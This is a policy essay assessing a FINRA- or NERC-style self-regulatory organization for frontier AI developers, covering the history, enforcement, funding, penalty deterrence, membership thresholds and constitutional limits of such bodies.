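# Self-regulatory organizations between industry and government: FINRA, NERC and a body for frontier AI

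## What a self-regulatory organization is and why one is proposed for frontier AI

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that makes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a statute and the supervision of a government agency. The United States has used SROs in securities trading since the 1930s, and Congress later authorized them for futures trading, the electric grid and horse racing. In 2026 Google, the chief executive of Google DeepMind and, according to Bloomberg, the US Treasury Secretary backed an SRO for artificial intelligence (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). It would regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

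These proposals respond to a separation between those who know about frontier AI and those who have power over it. Frontier developers are the first to see acceleration evidence, meaning data suggesting that AI systems are speeding up the development of better ones. Suppose that in January a company's engineers need four weeks to set up and run a certain kind of training experiment, and that by June AI agents do the same work in three days while one engineer checks the result. The company's managers can see this in their own project records, but outsiders learn of it only if the company tells them.

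The government can compel companies to act. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The government lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. Thomas describes this way of regulating as improvised and says that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thinks it works. An SRO is one way to combine the companies' knowledge with the government's power.

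### The features of an SRO

Two American bodies serve as the usual models. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, the binding technical rules for the high-voltage power grid. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC.

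FINRA and NERC each draw their authority from a statute, so a company cannot escape their rules by resigning. Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, according to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Writers on the subject often list mandatory membership as a defining feature of SROs because it keeps companies bound by the rules. Membership in NERC, however, is voluntary and free, while its standards apply to all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, under FERC's *Order Certifying North American Electric Reliability Corporation as the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006). An SRO needs a duty to comply, but compulsory membership is only one way to create it.

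FINRA can fine or suspend a firm that breaks its rules, or permanently bar it from the business. Penalties for violating a reliability standard can exceed $1 million per day for each violation, according to FERC, though the largest typically follow egregious failures.

FINRA and NERC are funded by the industries they oversee. Thomas puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, and all of it comes from industry fees. NERC charges the utilities that supply electricity to customers, in proportion to the energy those customers use, and FERC approves NERC's budget each year. Neither body depends on Congress for annual funding or has to keep to government pay scales.

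The supervising agency can overrule the self-regulatory organization. A reliability standard is not binding in the United States until FERC approves it. FERC can also reduce or cancel a penalty that NERC has imposed, and it can penalize a company directly if NERC does nothing. In securities, a firm that FINRA has disciplined can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

### Other ways to oversee an industry

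A voluntary industry body is an association that companies may join or leave and whose rules have no force of law. Frontier developers already have one, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. No statute backs it and no agency supervises it. According to Thomas, who regards it as an early form of SRO, every major American developer except xAI belonged to it as of April 2026. The term SRO is used loosely for bodies like this, and Thomas also applies it to the unsupervised body that nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident.

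A direct regulator is a government agency that writes the rules and enforces them with its own staff. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give such an agency most of an SRO's advantages, including industry funding, exemption from civil service pay scales and industry experts on its technical committees. But he argues that Congress has never done so. It does not, for instance, let civil servants earn $1 million a year, which is roughly what he expects a good AI engineer to cost. His argument depends on what Congress has done so far, so if Congress became willing to create such an agency, much of the case for an SRO would disappear.

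A licensed private auditor holds a government license to check companies against standards. California's SB 813, a bill still pending when Thomas wrote in April 2026, would set up a state commission to license "independent verification organizations". A company that passed their checks could gain some protection from liability. Participation would be voluntary, and Thomas objects that a developer willing to cut corners could stay out. He also objects that the companies would have no direct part in writing the standards, which would leave the commission short of their knowledge. An SRO writes the rules itself and can hire auditors to check compliance, so the two forms can work together.

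### Securities: from the NASD to FINRA

Investment houses formed a national trade group in 1912 with the stated aim of raising standards and protecting the investing public. It had no enforcement power, and many of its members preferred it that way, according to the SEC Historical Society, a non-profit that documents the history of securities regulation. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 allowed private industries to draw up codes with legal force, and the investment bankers wrote one. The Supreme Court struck down the Act in 1935, which also voided the code.

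The bankers and the SEC then worked to replace the lost legal force. Senator Francis Maloney introduced a bill in January 1938. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, the SEC had drafted most of it, and the industry's association then formed a committee, drawn mostly from large firms that the law would govern, to revise it.

The U.S. *Maloney Act* (1938) allowed associations of brokers and dealers to register with the SEC. To qualify, an association needed rules that gave members fair representation, divided dues equitably, protected investors and provided for discipline up to expulsion. A rule change took effect thirty days after the association filed it unless the SEC disapproved. The SEC could also strike out existing rules, reduce excessive penalties, and suspend or revoke the registration of an association that failed to enforce its own rules.

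The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered on August 7, 1939, and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year. No law then required firms to join. They joined because members could deal with one another at wholesale prices, while outsiders paid retail.

Stock exchanges also regulated their own members, so a firm that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange had to follow two rulebooks and was subject to two enforcement systems. The SEC (2007) approved a merger of the NASD with the exchange's member-regulation arm to produce a single set of rules. The merged body, FINRA, began work on July 30, 2007, with about 3,000 employees and more than 5,000 securities firms to oversee, according to FINRA's *NASD and NYSE Member Regulation Combine* (2007).

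### Electricity: from a voluntary council to NERC

In November 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without electricity. Utilities responded in 1968 by founding the National Electric Reliability Council, the first NERC. It wrote operating guides and relied on reciprocity and peer pressure to get utilities to follow them. After a blackout in New York City in 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose voluntary standards. According to NERC, the government never used this authority.

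On August 14, 2003, a high-voltage line in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and switched off. Three more lines did the same, an alarm system in a control room failed, and the overload spread from line to line. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout cut power to an area with an estimated 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. The task force listed seven violations of NERC's standards. It also found that some of the standards were unclear and that NERC had no authority to enforce any of them. It concluded that clear and mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout". Its first recommendation to the U.S. and Canadian governments was to make compliance mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations.

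In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section let FERC certify one independent organization to write and enforce reliability standards for every state except Alaska and Hawaii. NERC was the only applicant, and FERC certified it on July 20, 2006. NERC had submitted 107 standards, most of which restated its old voluntary guides, according to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024). FERC approved 83 of them in March 2007, and they became enforceable that June.

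At first, the legal force of the rules changed far more than their content. NERC could make this change within two years of the statute because it had almost four decades of written operating practice to convert. Frontier developers have voluntary safety frameworks, but most are only a few years old, so an AI body would have to write a larger share of its rules from scratch.

### Capture

Capture is a regulator's tendency to serve those it regulates at the public's expense. Government agencies show it too, but an SRO is more exposed because the companies it regulates fund it, supply much of its expertise and usually hold seats on its board.

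Members of the early NASD, for example, received a wholesale discount, which brought firms under the NASD's discipline. The SEC Historical Society describes the discount as "government-sanctioned cartelization" and counts it among the chief benefits the industry got from the arrangement. Congress had secured the industry's cooperation by granting it a privilege, and customers and non-members bore the cost.

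An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000. Thomas accepts that such a small membership concentrates power, but he thinks it also makes the companies easier to watch. He expects rivalry to help too, because a rule that burdens one developer more than others gives that developer's rivals a reason to want it enforced. This reasoning is weaker for a rule that would slow all of them.

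### The argument for an SRO

The case for an SRO rests on four claims: the industry knows more than government does, this knowledge permits faster action, government backing makes that action binding, and supervision keeps the body honest. Thomas developed his version with other dangers in mind, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own. The argument applies at least as well to evidence of acceleration, because so much of that evidence exists only inside the companies.

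Thomas points out that the details of training data, training methods and safety tests are either trade secrets or insiders' unwritten know-how. An SRO can pay market wages and borrow staff from its members, which helps it understand the evidence it is shown. But developers still have to show it that evidence, and a developer may have as much reason to hide an awkward result from a body its rivals help run as from a government agency. Companies also don't always understand their own position. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed to react to the loss of its lines because it lacked the information to see that it needed to.

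The claim about speed has mixed support. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect on publication, after which the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, and a full revision often takes a few months. A NERC reliability standard takes longer because a drafting team must prepare it, the public comments on it, a supermajority of industry groups must vote for it, and NERC's trustees must approve it before it goes to FERC. Since both bodies are SROs, the difference comes from how Congress and the industries built them. Thomas himself expects an SRO without outside pressure to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop.

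The history of the grid is good evidence that legal force matters, since voluntary standards had existed for 35 years before the 2003 blackout and utilities broke them that day. According to FERC, contact between trees and power lines set off most cascading outages before 2005, while more recent large disturbances have typically come from extreme weather. This is what one would expect if mandatory tree-trimming rules had worked, although other things changed over the same years. Competition makes legal force more important in AI. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and investors to the others, and when Anthropic dropped a central safety commitment in 2026, its stated reason was that competitors were "blazing ahead". A rule that binds every developer removes that excuse, at least among the companies that American law can reach.

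The claim about supervision is the one most at odds with the rest of the argument. The reason for giving the work to an SRO is that government knows too little to do it well, yet the safeguard against a self-serving SRO is that government will recognize and reject bad rules. Congress faced the same difficulty in section 215. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when it reviews the content of a standard, but it need not defer to NERC on how the standard would affect competition. This division works well if the main worry is that incumbents will write rules to hurt their rivals. It protects less well when the technical content itself is the danger, as it would be if an AI body's experts told the supervising agency that a jump in the pace of research was normal.

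## Giving a private body binding power over its industry

A statute that gives a private body power over its industry must specify whom the rules bind, what happens to a company that breaks them, who hears appeals, and who funds the body. Congress answered these questions differently for securities and electricity.

### Whom the rules bind

In securities, the duty to comply comes with membership. Section 15 of the Securities Exchange Act now requires broker-dealers that deal with the public to join an association registered under section 15A, which the Maloney Act added. In practice, that association is FINRA. The people who sell securities for these firms must also register with FINRA, so its rules apply to them too. According to FINRA, it had 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives at the end of 2025.

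Section 215 of the Federal Power Act requires anyone who uses, owns or operates part of the grid to follow NERC's reliability standards, whether or not they are a member of NERC. This includes federal power agencies, city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives, most of which FERC does not otherwise regulate. NERC keeps a public registry of the organizations it regulates and the functions each performs, and every standard names the functions it covers, so a company that only generates power does not have to follow rules written for transmission operators. A company can appeal to FERC if it thinks NERC has registered it wrongly.

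NERC's arrangement suits AI better because companies in the AI industry do different things. A statute could bind frontier developers, cloud companies that rent out chips and businesses that run someone else's model, while requiring only the developers to test models and only the cloud companies to report large training jobs. Thomas proposes part of this. He would make foreign developers follow the SRO's rules without giving them a vote, and he would put companies that deploy open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, directly under the supervising agency.

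### How FINRA disciplines a firm

FINRA looks for violations mainly by examining its members. In 2025 it carried out 970 routine examinations and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations of specific concerns, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

One recent case ended in expulsion. FINRA expelled the firm Reid & Rudiger and barred its two cofounders for churning, which means trading excessively in customers' accounts, as FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* records. Suppose that another firm faces the same charge and contests it. The case would go through these stages:

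1. An examiner notices that the firm trades some accounts far more often than the customers' goals could justify.
2. FINRA's enforcement staff investigate. They may offer a settlement, in which the firm accepts a sanction without a hearing.
3. If the firm refuses, the staff file a complaint. A hearing panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry, takes evidence and decides.
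4. The firm appeals to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, which can change the sanction.
5. The firm asks the SEC to review the council's decision.
6. The firm asks a federal court of appeals to review the SEC's decision.

This process gives the firm three appeals, two of them outside FINRA. It protects firms against a regulator their competitors help run, but it takes time. For an AI body, the statute would also have to say which sanctions apply during an appeal. Otherwise a developer could keep using a disputed model until it had a better one, by which time the case would no longer matter.

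The table below combines FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2020 to 2024 with its annual report for 2025. Disgorgement means giving up profits made by breaking the rules.

| Year | Fines and disgorgement | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | People barred | People suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $60.7 million | 2 | 2 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | $97.9 million | 1 | 3 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | $64.4 million | 7 | 3 | 227 | 328 |
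| 2023 | $103.2 million | 5 | 4 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | $75.6 million | 4 | 4 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | $77.6 million | 1 | 4 | 187 | 235 |

Over these six years, FINRA used its power to end careers far more often than its power to close firms, barring 1,289 people and expelling 20 firms.

A $26 million fine against Robinhood Securities made up about a third of the 2025 total, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Brian Rubin, a lawyer who represents securities firms, told the outlet that cases had fallen partly because the stock market had done well and partly because FINRA now settles more problems informally. Fewer cases could also result from better conduct or weaker enforcement, and the counts are not enough to tell which.

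### How NERC penalizes a utility

NERC leaves most enforcement to six regional entities, private bodies that each cover part of the grid. They audit companies and investigate disturbances under agreements that last five years and need FERC's approval.

When a regional entity finds a violation, it assesses the risk to the grid and proposes a penalty, which NERC reviews. The company has a right to notice and a hearing. Section 215 requires the penalty to bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of the company's efforts to fix it. NERC then files the penalty and the case record with FERC. The company has 30 days to ask for a review, and FERC can also start one itself. If neither acts, the penalty can take effect on the 31st day.

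The supervising agency therefore receives each penalty before it takes effect, while a FINRA case usually reaches the SEC only if the firm appeals. Under NERC's procedure, the supervisor of an AI body would regularly see how the body treats its members. The supervisor would need enough staff to read the filings, since a penalty that nobody questions becomes final.

FERC took a direct part in the largest cases. In February 2008 a fault at a substation near Miami spread across Florida and cut power to millions of customers for several hours. Florida Power & Light settled with FERC and NERC staff for $25 million in October 2009. It paid $10 million to NERC and $10 million to the US Treasury, and spent the other $5 million improving its system. After an outage in September 2011 left more than five million people in California, Arizona and Mexico without power, FERC's enforcement office led the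 investigations. Six organizations accepted penalties totaling $37.9 million, of which $27.65 million went to grid improvements. These cases are better evidence that an SRO and an agency can discipline the SRO's largest members together than that an SRO can do so alone.

### Who pays

FINRA expects operating revenue of $1,623 million and operating expenses of $1,224 million in 2026, according to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). About two thirds of the revenue comes from fees based on each firm's income, trading volume and number of representatives. Firms also pay for services such as registration and qualification exams. Another $114 million comes from contract work, mostly for stock exchanges. FINRA must file any new fee with the SEC.

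FINRA leaves fines out of its operating budget and does not base pay on them. Its board can spend fine money only on listed purposes, such as technology and investor education, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. This reduces FINRA's incentive to punish firms for income. FINRA also returns surplus fees to its members, and the rebates in its 2025 accounts came to $150 million, about twice that year's fines.

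NERC funds itself and the six regional entities through charges on utilities, which pass the cost on to electricity users in their bills. Each August NERC sends FERC a combined budget for all seven bodies. The cost is divided by energy use. The aluminum producer Alcoa challenged this method, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2009.

Thomas proposes something similar for AI. Companies that provide computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to everyone who uses their computing power. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate. This has a clear advantage over charging the members directly, since an SRO with a dozen members might otherwise get most of its income from two or three of them.

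A small levy on AI companies' spending on computing and infrastructure could raise enough to employ engineers. Anthropic's spending in this category rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. A 1% levy would have raised about $188 million from Anthropic alone, enough to employ about 188 engineers for a year at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each.

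But a levy on computing would reduce the body's income whenever it ordered AI developers to train less. FINRA aims to hold reserves worth at least a year of spending. An AI body would need a similar reserve, or a budget fixed in advance regardless of how much computing developers use.

### Fines and a developer's revenue

The maximum penalty for violating a reliability standard is $1,584,648 per day for each violation, according to *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The maximum normally rises with inflation each year, but the current amount dates from January 2025. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that a government shutdown kept statisticians from producing the price data needed for a 2026 increase, so agencies kept the old figures.

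Anthropic's share prospectus provides a frontier developer's income to compare with this ceiling. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Revenue in the same nine months of 2025 was $2.545 billion, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). Revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was therefore about $35.29 billion. A US prospectus must contain audited annual accounts, while results for part of a year are usually unaudited, so the first row below uses the most reliable figure.

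| Period | Revenue | Revenue per day | Maximum daily penalty as a share | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.6 million | 12.6% | 3 hours |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35.29 billion | $96.7 million | 1.6% | 24 minutes |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $184.3 million | 0.9% | 12 minutes |

A penalty equal to three hours of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was equal to twelve minutes of its revenue by the summer of 2026. Any fixed dollar cap on penalties would weaken in the same way while the industry grows this fast.

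Whether a fine deters a company also depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be fined. Let *R* be its daily revenue, *g* the share of that revenue that the violation adds, *p* the chance of a penalty, and *F* the daily fine. The fine deters a company that cares only about money if *pF* is greater than *gR*, which means the fine as a share of daily revenue must exceed *g*/*p*.

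Suppose that a developer skips a required safety test and releases a model 30 days early. The early release raises its revenue over those 30 days by 5%, and the developer has a 50% chance of being penalized. Based on average daily revenue for the twelve months to September 2026, the developer gains $145 million. The maximum penalty for one violation over 30 days is $47.5 million, so the expected penalty is at most $23.8 million. Breaking the rule is profitable unless the costs of serving the extra customers take up more than four fifths of the gain. If those costs are ignored, the fine would have to exceed 10% of daily revenue, or about $9.7 million a day, to deter the developer.

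The way a body counts violations can change this result. If the developer skipped ten tests and the body treated each as a violation, the expected penalty would rise to about $238 million and exceed the gain. A statute for AI should therefore define carefully what counts as one violation and set the maximum penalty as a percentage of revenue. It should also send the fines to the Treasury. A fine large enough to deter the developer in this example would be $290 million, nearly a quarter of FINRA's operating budget, and a body that kept such sums would have a strong interest in collecting them.

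Revenue also understates what a developer might gain. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, people familiar with the matter expected the share sale to value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If a month's lead over its rivals raised a $1.5 trillion valuation by 0.1%, Anthropic's owners would gain $1.5 billion. The company held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents in June 2026, enough to pay the maximum penalty for one violation every day for 194 years.

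### Withholding access to the market

A securities firm that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public and loses all the income from it. The cost of such a sanction rises with the firm's size, without any change in the law. If a regulator stopped Anthropic from selling any of its models, the company would lose about $97 million in revenue a day, or 61 times the maximum penalty for one violation.

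Thomas would require models to pass safety evaluations before deployment. He expects the SRO to impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and leave suspensions and large fines to the supervising agency. Leaving the most severe decisions to the government may help in court, but it would also make the SRO dependent on an agency that might act slowly or refuse to act.

Total exclusion may be hard to use against a company on which many others depend. NERC already has this problem, because disconnecting a utility would cut off the customers NERC is supposed to protect. Frontier developers are moving toward a similar position. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A regulator could more credibly withhold approval for a developer's next model, which would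 deprive the developer of new sales but do little harm to existing customers, who could keep the models they have.

Sanctions on individuals also avoid harm to customers, and FINRA's record suggests that an SRO will use them. Thomas suggests that the SRO could require a license for the safety officers who sign off on evaluations. The threat of losing it would give them a reason to refuse to sign off on a bad evaluation. But the executives who decide to release a model or start a training run often have more to gain, so the license requirement would have to cover them too.

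These sanctions would do little to limit acceleration if they applied only to sales, because a developer can use a model to speed up its own research before selling it. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and a ban on selling a new model would not stop this kind of use. Thomas would also require safety evaluations for models that developers use only internally, which in theory closes the gap.

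A statute could help enforce such a rule by barring cloud companies from supplying computing power for a training run that the SRO or its supervising agency had stopped. Anthropic, for example, has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with suppliers that include Amazon and Google. The ban would work less well against a developer that owns its data centers. Google also competes with the developers it supplies, so suppliers should never be the ones to decide whether to cut off a developer.

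### Defining membership for AI

A statute also has to say which companies count as frontier developers. Thomas would start with any entity that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 floating point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed the threshold. According to Thomas, only a handful of models on the market exceed it.

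Training compute is fairly easy to check, and a developer knows before a run starts whether it will cross the threshold. But compute measures the size of the run rather than what the model can do. As researchers find more efficient methods, a smaller run produces an equally capable model. This weakness is especially serious for a body that exists to detect AI accelerating AI research. If AI systems help discover better training methods, that acceleration could let dangerous models fall below the threshold.

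Revenue is easier to audit, but a revenue threshold takes effect late. Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. A threshold of $500 million in the last full year would have left it outside the SRO until early 2026. A laboratory that used its models only for research and sold nothing might never reach the threshold.

Capability comes closest to the actual concern. A test could measure, for example, how much of an AI researcher's work a model can do without help. But someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to its developer. A statute could solve this with two thresholds. Developers above a fairly low level of compute would have to submit their models for testing, and those whose models exceeded a set level of capability would take on the full duties of members.

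Existing members should not set these thresholds. They could set a high threshold to keep smaller rivals from voting on rules that will later bind them, or a low one to impose costs on those rivals. Thomas would have the supervising agency decide, with the SRO advising. The agency would know less about the technology and might set the threshold badly, but it would have no commercial interest in the result.

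The agency would have to work faster than FERC did in a similar case, when it issued orders between 2010 and 2014 revising the definition of the bulk electric system, the equipment that the reliability standards cover. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, grew almost twelvefold in a single year. Thomas therefore wants a power to designate companies one at a time, intended for newcomers that structure themselves to evade the rules. The same power could cover a small laboratory whose AI systems had begun to do most of its research, even if the laboratory fell below every general threshold.

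## Staying within constitutional and antitrust law

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body regulate others only if a government agency keeps final control. Antitrust law also restricts what competing companies may agree among themselves. Federal appeals courts disagree about how much an SRO may do before its supervising agency gets involved, so anyone drafting a statute for an AI SRO has to plan for more than one outcome.

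### From coal to horse racing

The doctrine comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases about coal. A 1935 statute let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, set wages and hours that every mine had to follow. The Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting that it gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. In 1937 Congress passed a new statute that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, but a government commission could approve, reject or change each proposal. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance".

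Courts have recently applied this test to a body modeled on FINRA. In 2020 Congress let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC at first had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. Judge Duncan recounts in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) that when people objected to the Authority's horseshoe rules, the FTC replied that it had no power to question them. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down this arrangement in November 2022. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or modify the Authority's rules, in language borrowed from the Maloney Act. *Off to the Races* (FBT Gibbons, 2026) reports that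 all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking arrangement have accepted it.

The supervisor of an AI body should therefore be able to change a rule simply because it disagrees with the policy. FERC has less power over NERC. It can reject a reliability standard or order NERC to write one, but it can't write the text itself. However, a politically motivated agency could use the power to edit rules to take over the drafting. Thomas would limit the agency's edits to subjects listed in the statute, require it to give reasons, and let courts settle disputes. These limits look compatible with the horseracing decisions as long as the agency keeps final authority over policy within the listed subjects.

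### The split over enforcement

In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the horseracing cases back to the appeals courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That case concerned a private company that prepares financial projections for a federal fund for affordable communications services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projections to decide how much telephone companies must pay into the fund. The Court allowed the arrangement because the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget, and could revise its projections before they took effect.

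The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld the horseracing law again in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority has no final say over rules or enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The court relied partly on the FTC's power to review each sanction afresh. It also reasoned that the FTC could make rules restricting the Authority's investigations.

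The Fifth Circuit disagreed in June 2026 and declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional. Duncan pointed out that the Authority can investigate people, demand their records, search their property and fine them before the FTC gets involved. A fine takes effect immediately unless an official suspends it, and if the accused person settles, the FTC may never look at the case. He compared this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, where the enthusiasts would clearly be enforcing the law even though the police department reviews the tickets later.

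One of his examples is a veterinarian who left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review it.

Duncan also rejected the Sixth Circuit's point about rules. The statute gives the Authority the power to investigate and sue, and he held that an agency can't use a rule to change a division of labor that Congress wrote into law. This disagreement matters less for a new statute, because Congress could itself require the AI body to get the agency's approval before issuing subpoenas, imposing penalties or going to court. That requirement would meet Duncan's main objection, and the Sixth Circuit would have no reason to object to it.

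The Fifth Circuit has put its own ruling on hold, and the Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision by July 2026, according to FBT Gibbons. Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The other side had until August 28 to respond, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026).

The Authority had defended itself by pointing to FINRA, which courts have repeatedly upheld. Duncan answered that the SEC has much more control over FINRA than the FTC has over the Authority. The table compares FINRA and the Authority with Thomas's proposal for AI.

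| Power of the agency | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the Authority | Supervisor in Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the private body's rules | Yes | Yes, since the amendment | Yes, on listed subjects |
| Enforce the rules itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discipline the private body | Yes, including ending its role | No power to end its role | Yes, by sanctions |
| Remove board members | Yes, for cause | No | No |

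Even so, FINRA's position is less secure than its long record suggests. Duncan expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. He noted that the older decisions upholding it dealt with the SEC's control over rules and didn't consider whether a private body may hold enforcement power. FINRA's examiners demand records without first asking the SEC, so part of his reasoning about investigations could also apply to them.

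### Alpine and the power to expel

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered FINRA's enforcement power in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). A FINRA panel had found that Alpine, a brokerage firm, misused customers' money, and had ordered it to stop. FINRA later accused the firm of violating the order many times and began an expedited case to expel it. The expulsion could take effect before the SEC had reviewed it, so the firm might go out of business before any government official had looked at the decision. Winning an appeal after that would be of little use to the firm.

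The court held in November 2024 that letting FINRA expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had completed its review or the time for requesting one had passed. The ruling was preliminary, and it let FINRA continue with the hearing. The court did not decide whether lesser sanctions also need prior review, or whether the Constitution requires the government to appoint FINRA's hearing officers.

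An AI body's most severe sanction may therefore have to wait for agency review. Suppose the body learns on a Monday that a developer has started a large training run without the required safety tests, and a hearing panel votes on Wednesday to exclude the developer from the market. If the reasoning in *Alpine* applies, the exclusion has no effect until the agency reviews it. If that takes 60 days, the time the FTC has to review a proposed horseracing rule, the training run may be finished by then.

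The body could instead order the developer to stop that one run for two weeks, which would do less damage than exclusion. *Alpine* leaves open whether an SRO could issue such an order alone, but the Fifth Circuit's reasoning suggests that it could not. Under a cautious statute, the SRO would gather the evidence and draft the order, and an agency official would confirm or reject it within, say, two days. The order would have to wait for that decision, but the SRO could prepare most of the case in advance.

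### Slaughter and the independence of a private board

The president now has more control over the agencies that would supervise an SRO. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop the president from removing FTC commissioners without cause. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

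Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on the principle that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. He accepted that some offices carry no executive power and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A new AI regulator that could fine companies and stop training runs would be hard to fit into that category.

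Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one supervising agency to another. He argues that independence has to come from the SRO's own board, which the president can't dismiss. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Critics see this as a way to escape accountability, because an unelected board that no elected official can dismiss would decide what some of the country's largest companies may build.

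The board would be less independent than Thomas's argument implies. The president could still replace the head of the supervising agency, and the new head could block the SRO's rules and refuse its budget. A president who wanted weaker regulation could probably get it this way. But a private board could protect the SRO's expertise better than its policies, because the staff would keep their jobs and their access to the companies. To reject a safety rule, the agency would also have to do so openly and give reasons.

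Full control over who sits on its board could also hurt the body in court. Duncan took the SEC's power to remove FINRA's board members as a sign that the government controls FINRA. Only the horseracing Authority's own board can remove its directors, and he counted that against the Authority. A compromise for AI would let the agency remove a governor for proven misconduct, but not for a policy disagreement.

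### The Appointments Clause objection

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that supervision can't solve the problem. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets. He relies on the Appointments Clause, which requires the president to appoint officers of the United States with Senate consent. Congress may let the president, the courts or department heads appoint lower-ranking officers without that consent. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law without being appointed in any of these ways, so in Morgan's view FINRA is unconstitutional and a copy of it for AI would be too. The foundation made the same argument about FINRA in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

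The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar challenge to the horseracing Authority, although it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. It applied the test from *Lebron* (1995), in which the Supreme Court treated the passenger railroad Amtrak as part of the government. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to serve government objectives, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Authority's founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the horseracing statute, and the government appoints none of its directors. The Fifth Circuit concluded that the Authority was private and not subject to the Appointments Clause.

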